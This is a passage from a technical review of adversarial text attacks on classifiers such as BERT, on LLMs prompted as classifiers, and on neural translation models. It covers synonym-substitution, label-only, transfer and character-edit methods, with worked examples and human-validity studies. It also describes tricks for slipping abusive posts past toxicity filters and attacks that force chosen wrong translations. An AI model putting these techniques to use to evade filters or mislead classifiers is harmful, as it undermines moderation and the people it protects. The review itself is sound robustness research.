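Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 examples from each dataset. These are the results for BERT:

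| | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI sentence pairs | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| Film reviews, one sentence (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

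On the short film reviews, the attack changed three or four words out of 20. In one review, a critic complained of characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". The attack changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The classifier, a smaller network than BERT, then classified the review as positive.

TextFooler easily made the fake-news models label real articles as fake, but had much more trouble making them label fake articles as real, a difference that the overall result hides. The error an attacker would want was the harder one to cause, as it was with DeepWordBug and spam.

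On IMDB, TextFooler had a success rate of 99.7% and changed 5.1% of the words, compared with 97.0% and 14.7% for the genetic attack. On SNLI, TextFooler's success rate was 95.8% and the genetic attack's was 70.0%, partly because TextFooler had an easier goal. It could stop at any wrong label, while the genetic attack was targeted and had to produce a specific one.

The ranking matters a great deal when the number of edits is fixed. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words in a random order, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on film reviews, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI. The sentence check makes the attack somewhat less successful but gives better synonyms. Without it, accuracy on film reviews fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, but the attack replaced "expressive" with "diction" rather than "affective".

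Two judges gave 92% of the altered film reviews and 85% of the altered SNLI pairs the same label as the originals. However, later human studies found that many of TextFooler's examples change the meaning. Some of its synonyms fit a different sense of the word they replace. For example, it replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

Training BERT on the attack's examples helped only a little. Its accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

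### Other sources of synonyms

Several attacks also rank words and replace them, but differ in one part of the method. PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues' (2019) *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words that lexicographers compiled by hand. It also swaps names for similar names, though the version in TextAttack uses only WordNet synonyms.

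PWWS finds the best synonym for every word before it decides on an order. Let $\Delta P_i$ be the fall in the correct label's probability when the best synonym replaces word $i$, and let $S_i$ be the word's saliency, the fall when an "unknown" marker replaces it. PWWS ranks words by

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i$$

Suppose the saliencies in the rocket headline equal the drops in the probability of Sci/Tech listed in the deletion table. The first factor is then 0.18 for "rocket" and 0.16 for "study". If the best synonym lowers the probability by 0.18 for "rocket" and 0.25 for "study", the scores are 0.033 and 0.040, so PWWS replaces "study" first. TextFooler starts with "rocket" even if no good synonym for it exists.

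The drawback of PWWS is that WordNet offers few synonyms for many words. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) lists success rates for PWWS against a small convolutional network of 95.5% on IMDB but only 43.3% on AG News. IMDB reviews are longer than AG News items, so the attack has many more words to try.

Candidate replacements can also come from a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words from their context. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one such model, BERT, to attack classifiers built from BERT itself. It reports higher success with fewer changed words than earlier attacks. *BAE* (2020) describes a similar attack that can also insert new words next to the important ones.

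These candidates fit the sentence better than words from a fixed list, since a masked model is unlikely to put "testify" where "shows" belongs. But as with GAversary, a word that fits the gap can mean something different from the original, so the attacks still need a check on meaning.

A masked model is especially useful in languages without a large synonym database. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (*destroR*, 2025) ran TextFooler and BAE on five models that classify Bangla text as positive, negative or neutral, and counted any change from the correct label as a success. BAE succeeded on 54.2% of the texts, more than their own attacks did, which rewrote whole sentences or had stricter limits on changes in meaning.

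### Attacks that see only the label

TextFooler needs the model's probabilities, but many commercial services return only a label. Maheshwary and colleagues' attack needs only the label. It first replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes. This usually alters more words than necessary, so the attack then restores original words wherever doing so leaves the label wrong. Finally, a genetic algorithm searches for closer synonyms for the words that are still changed, rejecting any version that the model classifies correctly.

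The attacker can measure the similarity between two texts without the model, so the search uses the model only to check whether the label is still wrong. It accepts any wrong label the random start produces. In a question about antivirus software, the attack changed the label from Technology to Music by replacing "computer" with "machinery".

This attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 5.8% by changing 12.2% of the words, beating TextFooler on both measures. It did so despite having less information, probably because it searched for longer, with 30 candidates and up to 100 generations. Maheshwary and colleagues didn't count queries in their comparison with TextFooler.

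Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, did limit them. Their attack starts from the same kind of random alteration, then repeatedly picks one of the changed words, proposes another synonym, and calculates whether the new text is worth a query. The calculation favours texts with fewer changed words, a meaning closer to the original and better grammar, as well as positions where earlier changes coincided with a wrong label. Because the attack picks positions at random, it can return to a word it has already changed.

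These are the results against BERT with the smallest of three budgets:

| | Queries allowed | TextFooler's success rate | Label-only attacks' success rate | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by best label-only rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| AG News | 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Yelp | 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

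All the label-only attacks have the same success rate because they share the random start, which either finds a wrong label or fails. LBA improves on the others by altering fewer words. TextFooler does badly because it ranks the words before it tries any synonyms. For a Yelp review, which averages 152 words, the ranking uses about three-quarters of the 200 queries.

The high success rates on short reviews are partly misleading, because in many cases the changes may have altered the correct answer. When LBA had a budget of 100 queries, ten volunteers gave only 70.4% of its altered MR sentences their original label, compared with 90.6% on IMDB.

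### Attacks built on substitute models

An attacker can avoid most queries to the target model by building the adversarial example against other models and hoping that it transfers. This rarely works well with only one other model. When Jin and colleagues tried TextFooler's examples on models other than the one they were made for, 10% to 25% of the IMDB examples and 32% to 51% of the SNLI examples still caused an error.

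SEP-Attack, from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses four substitute models at once. When the target is BERT, these are ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are both related to BERT, and two smaller networks. For each model, the attack measures how much higher the correct label scores than the highest-scoring wrong label. It then searches for a text that minimizes the weighted sum of these differences. Repeating the search with four different sets of weights gives about 40 candidate texts.

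Liu and colleagues object that deleting a word changes the context of all the others, which makes TextFooler's importance scores unreliable. SEP-Attack still ranks words by deletion, but it corrects mistakes by first changing more of the text than the final limit allows, then undoing the changes that contribute least.

The attack chooses which ten candidates to send to the victim by making further small changes to each and checking whether the substitute models still do badly. A candidate that works only with one exact wording is less likely to fool a different model. The attack succeeds if any of the ten fools the victim.

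| Success rate against BERT | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, 100 queries | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |
| Best rival, 100 queries | 63.1% | 40.5% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| SEP-Attack, 10 queries | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |

TextFooler's figures for the two long-text datasets mean little, since 100 queries are too few to rank the words in an average review by importance. The comparison with the best rival is fairer, though SEP-Attack has the extra advantage of substitute models that already perform the victim's task. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack also fooled Google's commercial sentiment service 75.3% of the time and Alibaba's 64.1%, again with ten queries.

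### Finding the important words with fewer queries

An attacker who has probabilities but no substitutes can save queries when ranking the words. An earlier method, BinarySelect, deletes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half that matters more, and repeats until one word is left. For a 200-word review, this finds a word in about 16 queries instead of 200. It can miss an important word if the half containing it matters less overall.

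*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) proposes deleting whole sentences first, then single words within the most important sentence. For a review with ten sentences of 20 words each, finding the first word to replace takes 30 queries instead of 200. The saving over a whole attack is smaller because the attack has to find further words and try synonyms for each. Against DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, the average number of queries on IMDB fell by 15%, from 425 with word-by-word ranking to 362, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%.

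Belde and colleagues claim a larger reduction in queries, of up to 25.8%, and give the example of a fall from 484 to 362. But 484 is the count for BinarySelect, which needed more queries than word-by-word ranking in this test. Against Llama 3, the sentence-based method needed 436 to 459 queries, more than the 430 needed by word-by-word ranking.

### Large language models

Synonym attacks also work on chat models prompted to act as classifiers. The table includes one such attack, CEAttack, from Formento, Foo and Ng's (2025) *Confidence Elicitation*. The query counts for CEAttack and word-by-word ranking are averages over successful attacks, while the other counts are limits on the number of queries allowed.

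| Attack | Model | Queries | Reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word ranking, WordNet synonyms | Llama 3 | 430 | 98% (IMDB) | – |
| LBA | Llama 2 7B | 200 | 63.1% (Yelp) | – |
| LBA | Vicuna 7B | 200 | 74.7% (Yelp) | – |
| LBA | "GPT-4o" | 200 | 50.7% (Yelp) | – |
| SEP-Attack | Llama 3 8B | 10 | 65.0% (Yelp) | 38.7% |
| SEP-Attack | Mistral 7B | 10 | 72.9% (Yelp) | 41.6% |
| SEP-Attack | GPT-3.5 | 10 | 64.4% (Yelp) | 32.3% |
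| CEAttack | Llama 3 8B | 26 and 42 | 19.7% (SST-2) | 30.7% |
| CEAttack | Mistral 7B | 25 and 43 | 17.9% (SST-2) | 38.3% |

The datasets and rules differ too much to rank the attacks. The first attack could change every word of a long review, while CEAttack could change at most five words, often in a single sentence. GPT-4o is in quotation marks because the version Guo and colleagues name is a small text-to-speech model, so it isn't clear which model they attacked. All the models in the table date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

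CEAttack estimates the missing probabilities from the model's own confidence ratings. It first prompts the model for up to 20 guesses at the label, then prompts it to rate each guess from "Lowest" to "Highest". The attack converts the ratings into one to five points and adds them up for each label. If "positive" gets nine points and "negative" gets three, the estimated probability of "positive" is 0.75. The attack then tries counter-fitted synonyms for up to five randomly chosen words and keeps any change that lowers the correct label's estimated probability.

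In one film review, replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" in the phrase "refreshingly serious look" raised the classifier's score for the negative label from 0.13 to 0.33. Then replacing "look" with "heed" raised the score to 0.78 and changed the predicted label from positive to negative.

This feedback helped CEAttack succeed against Llama 3 8B on the review sentences about twice as often as the best label-only alternative (19.7% against 9.7%), with fewer than a third of the queries per success. Its highest success rate, 45.7%, came on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its correctness there, so good feedback can't fully explain the result. Llama answered only 60% of the questions correctly before the attack, not far above guessing, and answers that are close to guesses are probably easy to change.

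Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, adapted TextFooler to lower the confidence a model states in its answer, with any change to the answer itself being a side effect. The adapted attack ranks words by how much the stated confidence falls when it deletes each one, then chooses synonyms that lower it further.

In tests on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, with three sets of questions and four ways of asking for confidence, TextFooler lowered the stated confidence on an average of 29.3% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points where it worked. It also changed an average of 22.2% of the answers that had been correct. A cruder attack that tried random synonyms, swapped neighbouring words and deleted others lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions and changed 42.0% of the correct answers. The cruder attack could make more kinds of edit, including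 deletions that can remove information needed for the answer. TextFooler's ranking of words didn't make up for its stricter limits on edits, but the comparison doesn't show that ranking is useless.

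## Whether the altered sentences keep their meaning

Synonym attacks rely on automatic checks to keep the correct answer unchanged. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) had people judge how well those checks had worked for TextFooler and the genetic attack.

They first separated four constraints that an attack on text may have to satisfy:

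| Constraint | Original | Altered text that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" | "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" |
| Grammar | "A grating, emaciated flick" | "A grates, lanky flick" |
| Overlap (few characters changed) | "a summer's day" | "a 5umm3r's day" |
| Not arousing suspicion | "Great character interaction" | "Gargantuan character interaction" |

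TextFooler produced three of these examples, and Morris and colleagues made up the one for overlap. They didn't test overlap on people because a program can count the changed characters.

Not every attacker needs to meet all four conditions. Someone trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. Someone distributing an illegal PDF doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the readers know about the alterations and don't mind. An alteration can keep a sentence's meaning and still change the correct answer. If a model has to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label.

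### What the raters and the grammar checker found

Morris and colleagues had ten crowd workers rate each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. The workers saw the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70.

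These ratings are worse than the papers that introduced the attacks suggest, partly because the questions differed. Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers how similar the texts were, and people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words, even if the changed words reverse the meaning. The new ratings are also rough, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer.

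Morris and colleagues tested grammar with LanguageTool, a free rule-based checker. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, cases of "a" before a plural noun rose from 20 to 294, and phrases like "to knew" rose from 2 to 123.

In a test of whether people could spot TextFooler's changes, workers judged which film-review sentences in a mixed set were real and which were altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences as computer-altered, and 19% of the real ones.

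### Setting the thresholds from human judgements

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but uses stricter checks. To set the first threshold, they showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the words' counter-fitted embeddings and chose a minimum of 0.9. They report that TextFooler accepts anything above 0.5, but Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7.

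With that fixed, they generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ratings for 100 examples at each level. On average, workers agreed that the sentences kept their meaning at 0.98. TFAdjusted also rejects any replacement that causes LanguageTool to report a new error.

These are the results against BERT. MNLI, like SNLI, consists of sentence pairs.

| | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
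|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the fall in the attack's success rate. Removing it raised the rate back to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset. Removing only the sentence threshold gave 23% to 45%. Removing only the grammar check added less than two points, so the attack hardly depended on bad grammar, though it was common in TextFooler's output.

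The low success rates don't show how many valid examples exist. A threshold set where the average rater agrees that the meaning is kept rejects good replacements that score below it and accepts some bad ones.

TFAdjusted's adversarial examples were better than TextFooler's, but neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack when added to its training data, averaged over five training runs. From 9,595 training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 examples and TFAdjusted 825. Adding TextFooler's examples slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. Jin and colleagues had reported a modest gain in robustness, but results varied so much between runs that they may have trained only one model and been lucky.

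### The two searches under the same checks

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack. But TextFooler also had looser rules, with a minimum word similarity of 0.5 against 0.75. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both searches with identical checks on 1,000 film-review sentences:

| Checks | Greedy search, success | Genetic search, success | Greedy search, queries | Genetic search, queries |
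|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 95.0% | 77 | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 12.0% | 27 | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's both times, which reverses the published ranking. Its lead under the strict checks is at most 14 sentences, which could be chance, and it needed more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent lead came from what it accepted as a synonym, since changing the checks shifted the success rate by about 80 points, compared with at most four for changing the search.

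### The case that BERT is robust

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) extended the criticism to four attacks. Crowd workers saw 100 single-word replacements from each attack, with a few surrounding words, and rated them on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the replacement kept the meaning.

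| | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE did worst, although it requires higher sentence similarity than TextFooler or BERT-ATTACK. The words BERT predicts for a masked position can evidently change a sentence's meaning without changing its embedding much.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an example as valid only if every replacement is. If a share $p$ of replacements is valid and the attack changes $n$ words, they estimate the chance of a valid example as $p^n$. For TextFooler that is 24% with one changed word, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful examples and about 1% of BAE's are valid. They therefore claim that 96% to 99%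 of the examples don't preserve meaning.

That claim is probably too strong. The formula treats replacements in a text as independent, but some texts offer better synonyms than others. In the extreme case, where a text's replacements are either all good or all bad, 24% of TextFooler's examples would be valid however many words it changed. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate instead overstates how many examples are valid, since readers become less forgiving as the number of changes grows. The ratings have problems too. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers added a note with an example to stress that the question was about meaning.

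Hauser and colleagues' experiments on the similarity checks are more convincing. When they made TextFooler compare each new version with the original text instead of the previous version, at about the same threshold, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences cut the success rate to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

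They also found that the attacks tend to insert words that were rare in the training data. On AG News, the median word TextFooler removed appeared 736 times in that data, and the median replacement appeared 18 times. Training BERT on texts in which words had been replaced with randomly chosen neighbours reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. Adding a second step, which classifies eight randomly altered copies of each text and sums the scores, brought the rate below 5%. But the attack chose its substitutions using the model without that step, so an attacker who could query the whole system might succeed more often.

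### Asking people for the label

A reader can find that a sentence has changed its meaning and still give it the same label. "A baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" says something new about the film, but its sentiment label depends on whether it is still praise. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked people about both the meaning and the label.

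They ran nine word-based attacks on DistilBERT models trained on IMDB, Yelp and short film reviews, and showed the results to 378 people. Each participant first read five altered and five original texts, mixed together, without being told which were which. For each text, participants labelled the sentiment and judged whether a computer had altered it. Later they compared four altered texts with their originals and rated how well the meaning survived, from 1 to 4.

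| | Given the original label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

BAE's 55.4% is barely better than guessing between two labels, so its texts had nearly lost their sentiment. TextFooler's 85.9% isn't significantly below the figure for unaltered texts. Its sentences read oddly and differ in meaning from the originals, but people can usually still tell whether they are positive or negative.

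The measured success of an attack therefore depends heavily on what counts as a valid example. Hauser and colleagues measured a success rate of 90.5% for TextFooler on Yelp. If only 4% of the successful examples are valid, as they found, then under 4% of reviews have a valid adversarial example. If we instead count the 85.9% that kept their label in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, the share is about 78%. The second figure is only a rough guide because the samples differ, but both figures describe the same attack.

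Participants who knew how many words had changed identified 52% of them. They reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found them in only 17.7%, so it is a poor substitute for readers. Texts with more changed words looked more suspicious but didn't lose their original label more often. The study sampled texts evenly across levels of change, up to 40% of the words, so its averages don't describe an attack's typical output.

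Edits are more likely to change the correct label in tasks about facts. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski et al., 2024) describes an entry in a competition to fool classifiers that detect misinformation, propaganda and rumours. The entry's examples had automatic similarity scores from 0.68 to 0.86, but human annotators found that only 11% preserved the meaning. In the researchers' own sample, about half the edits introduced false information, such as turning "a professional athlete" into "a professional maid". Another quarter reversed the claim, and a fact-checking model should change its answer in both cases.

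### Valid examples that remain

The models are still vulnerable to synonym substitution. Even under the strict checks, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT label the sentence positive.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark from altered sentences that passed human review. They generated examples for five language tasks and had five people label each one that passed the automatic filters. They kept an example if at least four of the five gave it the original label. On film-review sentences, TextFooler's success rate was 95.4% before filtering and 9.0% after.

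The abstract of "Adversarial GLUE" states that around 90% of examples changed the meaning or misled people. This overstates the problem, because automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before people judged them, either for changing too many words or for failing to fool two other models. People disagreed too much about 30% to 40% of the rest and gave another 20% to 30% a different label.

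The remaining examples were still hard for models. BERT averaged 33.7% on the benchmark, compared with 85.8% on the original tasks, and the best model tested, DeBERTa, fell from 92.7% to 60.9%. The benchmark also contains distracting sentences and examples written by people, but DeBERTa scored only 65.1% on the part made with TextFooler. The scores are low partly because the examples were selected for having already fooled three models. The results show that valid examples exist, but not how common they are.

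Edits to a prompt's instructions may preserve meaning better. For *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers compared altered prompts with the originals and found at least 85% acceptable.

A different defence is that real attackers don't care how a text reads. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, point out that someone posting abuse wants the text to get past the filter and still offend, and it can look strange as long as it does both.

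This makes bad grammar acceptable, but it doesn't help synonym attacks much, because they often remove the abusive meaning. In one offensive post, PWWS changed "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer". Chen and colleagues compared such attacks with ROCKET, a set of simple tricks they had seen real users use, including spaces inside words, typos and harmless words added at the end. With the attacker seeing only the model's labels, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time on a set of hateful and offensive tweets, and TextFooler 10.4%. People also rated how well the harmful meaning of toxic texts survived, on a scale from 0 to 2. ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-ATTACK 0.35.

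*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) studies models that link text and images. It cites a finding that 56.5% of one attack's examples changed the meaning, and studies character edits instead. Character edits can also change the meaning, since changing one letter can turn a word into a different word.

### Language models as writers and judges

Large language models can suggest replacements that suit the sentence better than neighbours from a fixed list. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that both people and GPT-4 rated such examples well above those of older attacks. Researchers still use the older lists, however. Formento and colleagues, for example, describe neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings as previously vetted synonyms, but the ratings that Morris and colleagues collected suggest that this description is wrong for pairs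 with a similarity below 0.9.

More often, researchers now use a language model as the judge. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label the texts that their label-only attack had altered to fool BERT:

| | Originals given the correct label | Altered texts given the original label |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 66.2% |
| AG News | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% |

Short reviews lose the most meaning, because one or two words may express the whole opinion. The topic of a news article is harder to obscure. GPT-4o labeled only 15.5% of the altered news articles as fully understood, but it still usually identified the topic correctly.

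When the judge disagrees with the original label, either the edit changed the correct label or it misled the judge as well. The second is a real possibility, because Guo and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 71.7% of the short reviews against a model they call GPT-4o. However, their human volunteers gave a similar figure for short reviews (70.4%, with a larger query budget), which suggests that many labels really had changed.

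Judges can also be too lenient. *YESciEval* (2025) found that a small Llama model scored scientific answers too generously when researchers had deliberately corrupted them. *perturber* (2026), a tool for rewriting test inputs, uses the larger Llama 3.3 70B to compare 313 pairs of texts. It reports how many characters changed alongside the verdicts, because a judge could otherwise score well by approving texts that had barely changed.

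The automatic checks inside an attack are also models, so *TextFooler's* sentence encoder can make mistakes just as the classifier can. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore proposes attacking the checks directly to see how easily they fail.

### When the correct answer changes

The usual condition for an untargeted success, $f(x') \neq y$, uses the correct label of the original text. What matters is whether the model is wrong about the altered text. If $y'$ is the correct label of that text, the condition should be $f(x') \neq y'$. The two conditions are the same only if $y' = y$, which is what the attacks assume and the human studies dispute. For a review that began as positive, there are four cases to consider:

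| Correct label after the edit | Model's answer | Usual count | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Success | The model was wrong |
| Negative | Negative | Success | The model was right |
| Negative | Positive | Failure | The model missed the change |
| Unclear | Negative | Success | No answer is clearly wrong |

The second case occurred in Morris and colleagues' sample. TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's answer changed from negative to positive, which is hard to call an error. The third case is a real error that the usual count misses, and *Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) describes attacks that deliberately produce it.

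An untargeted search also tends to find edits that change the sentence's meaning. It keeps whichever replacement most lowers the probability of the original label, and with a good classifier, that is often a word that changes the sentiment. The more accurate the classifier, the more the search depends on its checks to reject such words. If the checks are loose, a high attack success rate can partly reflect the classifier responding correctly to changes in meaning.

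An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, which isn't a well-defined goal until someone has established $y'$, the right answer for the altered text. Choosing a target label $t$ in advance makes the model's output easier to check, because it must equal $t$, but the edit may have made $t$ the correct answer. The attacker therefore needs $y'$ in both cases, and for ordinary sentences the most reliable way to get it is still to ask several people.

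## Making a text model give a chosen wrong answer

In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", and Israel wrongly arrested a Palestinian as a result. The system had mistaken one word for another that differed by one character. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, note that "fish bicycle" would have been just as wrong a translation but would not have led to an arrest. They argue that some errors matter much more than others, and they describe attacks that try to cause a particular error.

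### Removing a word or replacing it

Like HotFlip, the attacks use character gradients to estimate how much each one-character edit would change the model's loss. They differ from HotFlip only in the loss they use. Let $J(x, y)$ be the translation model's loss on the correct translation $y$ of a source text $x$. Let $t$ be a word in the translation and $t'$ the word the attacker wants instead.

| Attack | Goal | Quantity to maximise |
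|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Make the translation worse | $J(x, y)$ |
| Removal | Get rid of the word $t$ | $J(x, y_t)$, the loss on that word alone |
| Targeted | Put $t'$ in place of $t$ | $-J(x, y_{t'})$ |

Maximising $-J(x, y_{t'})$ makes the model as confident as possible in $t'$. The removal attack makes the single best edit at each step. The targeted attack is harder, so it uses a beam search of width five. Both attacks can change up to 20% of the characters.

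Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a model with the same design as Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN, again on TED talks. They did not let the attack turn one real word into another, because a system given "nackt" (naked) instead of "nacht" (night) should change its translation.

In one German sentence, the attack changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", and the English translation changed from "therapist" to "psychopath". In another, a removal attack changed "verdammt" to "öberdammt", and "damn" disappeared from the translation.

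An attack that turns the whole translation into gibberish also removes the word, so the measure of success has to take the rest of the sentence into account. Let $T$ be the original translation, $T_{adv}$ the translation after the attack, and $T_p$ a perfect result, in which only the chosen word has changed. The attack succeeds if

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

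where a higher $\alpha$ demands a cleaner result. Suppose the translation has ten different words and the attacker wants to change the fifth. A perfect attack leaves a BLEU score of about 66 against the original. If the attack also spoils the ninth word, the score falls to about 39 and the ratio is 0.60. (An attack that changed nothing would have a ratio above 1, so the formula only makes sense once the word has gone.)

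### What the untargeted test missed

For the untargeted test, Ebrahimi and colleagues made one edit in every word, and compared edits chosen by gradient with random ones. These are the BLEU scores for French, where lower means a more damaging attack:

| | Flip | Insertion | Deletion | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by gradient | 4.27 | 4.74 | 4.99 | 4.87 |
| Random | 6.98 | 4.85 | 5.86 | 5.20 |

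Using the gradient made a clear difference only for flips, where the attacker has the whole alphabet to choose from. In German and Czech, random swaps did slightly more damage than swaps chosen with the gradient.

In the removal test, by contrast, successfully removing a word from a French talk's translation took an average of 1.9 character changes with gradients and 7.7 with random edits. The gradient attack also sent about a quarter as many queries (2,300 against 8,900), but computing the gradients made the running times similar.

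Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that untargeted tests are a poor way to evaluate attacks on a system as brittle as machine translation. The model scored about 37.5 on clean French. Random edits to every word brought that down to between 5 and 7, so even a much better attack could lower the score only slightly more. Removing one word from the translation while keeping the others takes precision that random edits lack.

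The conclusion is sound for this test, but the number of edits probably matters as much as the attack's goal. The untargeted attack edited every word at once, while the removal attack could stop after one or two changes. An untargeted test can also distinguish good attacks from bad ones if it counts edits, as Gil and colleagues did when they compared HotFlip with random letter changes.

They tested their own defense only against untargeted attacks, the kind of test they criticise. Training the French model on gradient-chosen edits raised its BLEU score under such edits from 5.4 to 31.9 and hardly changed its score on clean text. Training on random edits of the same types raised the score under gradient-chosen edits only to 13.6. These results don't show whether the training would stop someone from removing or replacing a chosen word.

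### Less likely words

A news classifier might have three wrong labels, but these translation models had vocabularies of between 49,000 and 69,000 English words. Many of those words are almost impossible to produce at a given position in the translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore set targets by rank. The easiest target was the word with the second-highest probability at that position.

Even this was much harder than removing a word. Attacks aiming for the 100th most likely word succeeded less than a tenth as often as those aiming for the second most likely.

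To change "feminist" to "ruin", the second most likely word, the attack needed two edits, which turned "Feministin" into "FbeminisMin". The rest of the translation stayed the same. To change "competition" to "throwaway", the 100th most likely word, it needed many more, which turned "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No German reader could recover the original word from that, so it isn't clear what the correct translation would be. Some of the few successes with unlikely words may therefore not be adversarial examples.

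### Any word, anywhere in the output

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) had far more success with arbitrary words in *Seq2Sick*. Their white-box attack replaces whole words in the input so that one or more chosen keywords appear anywhere in the model's translation or summary.

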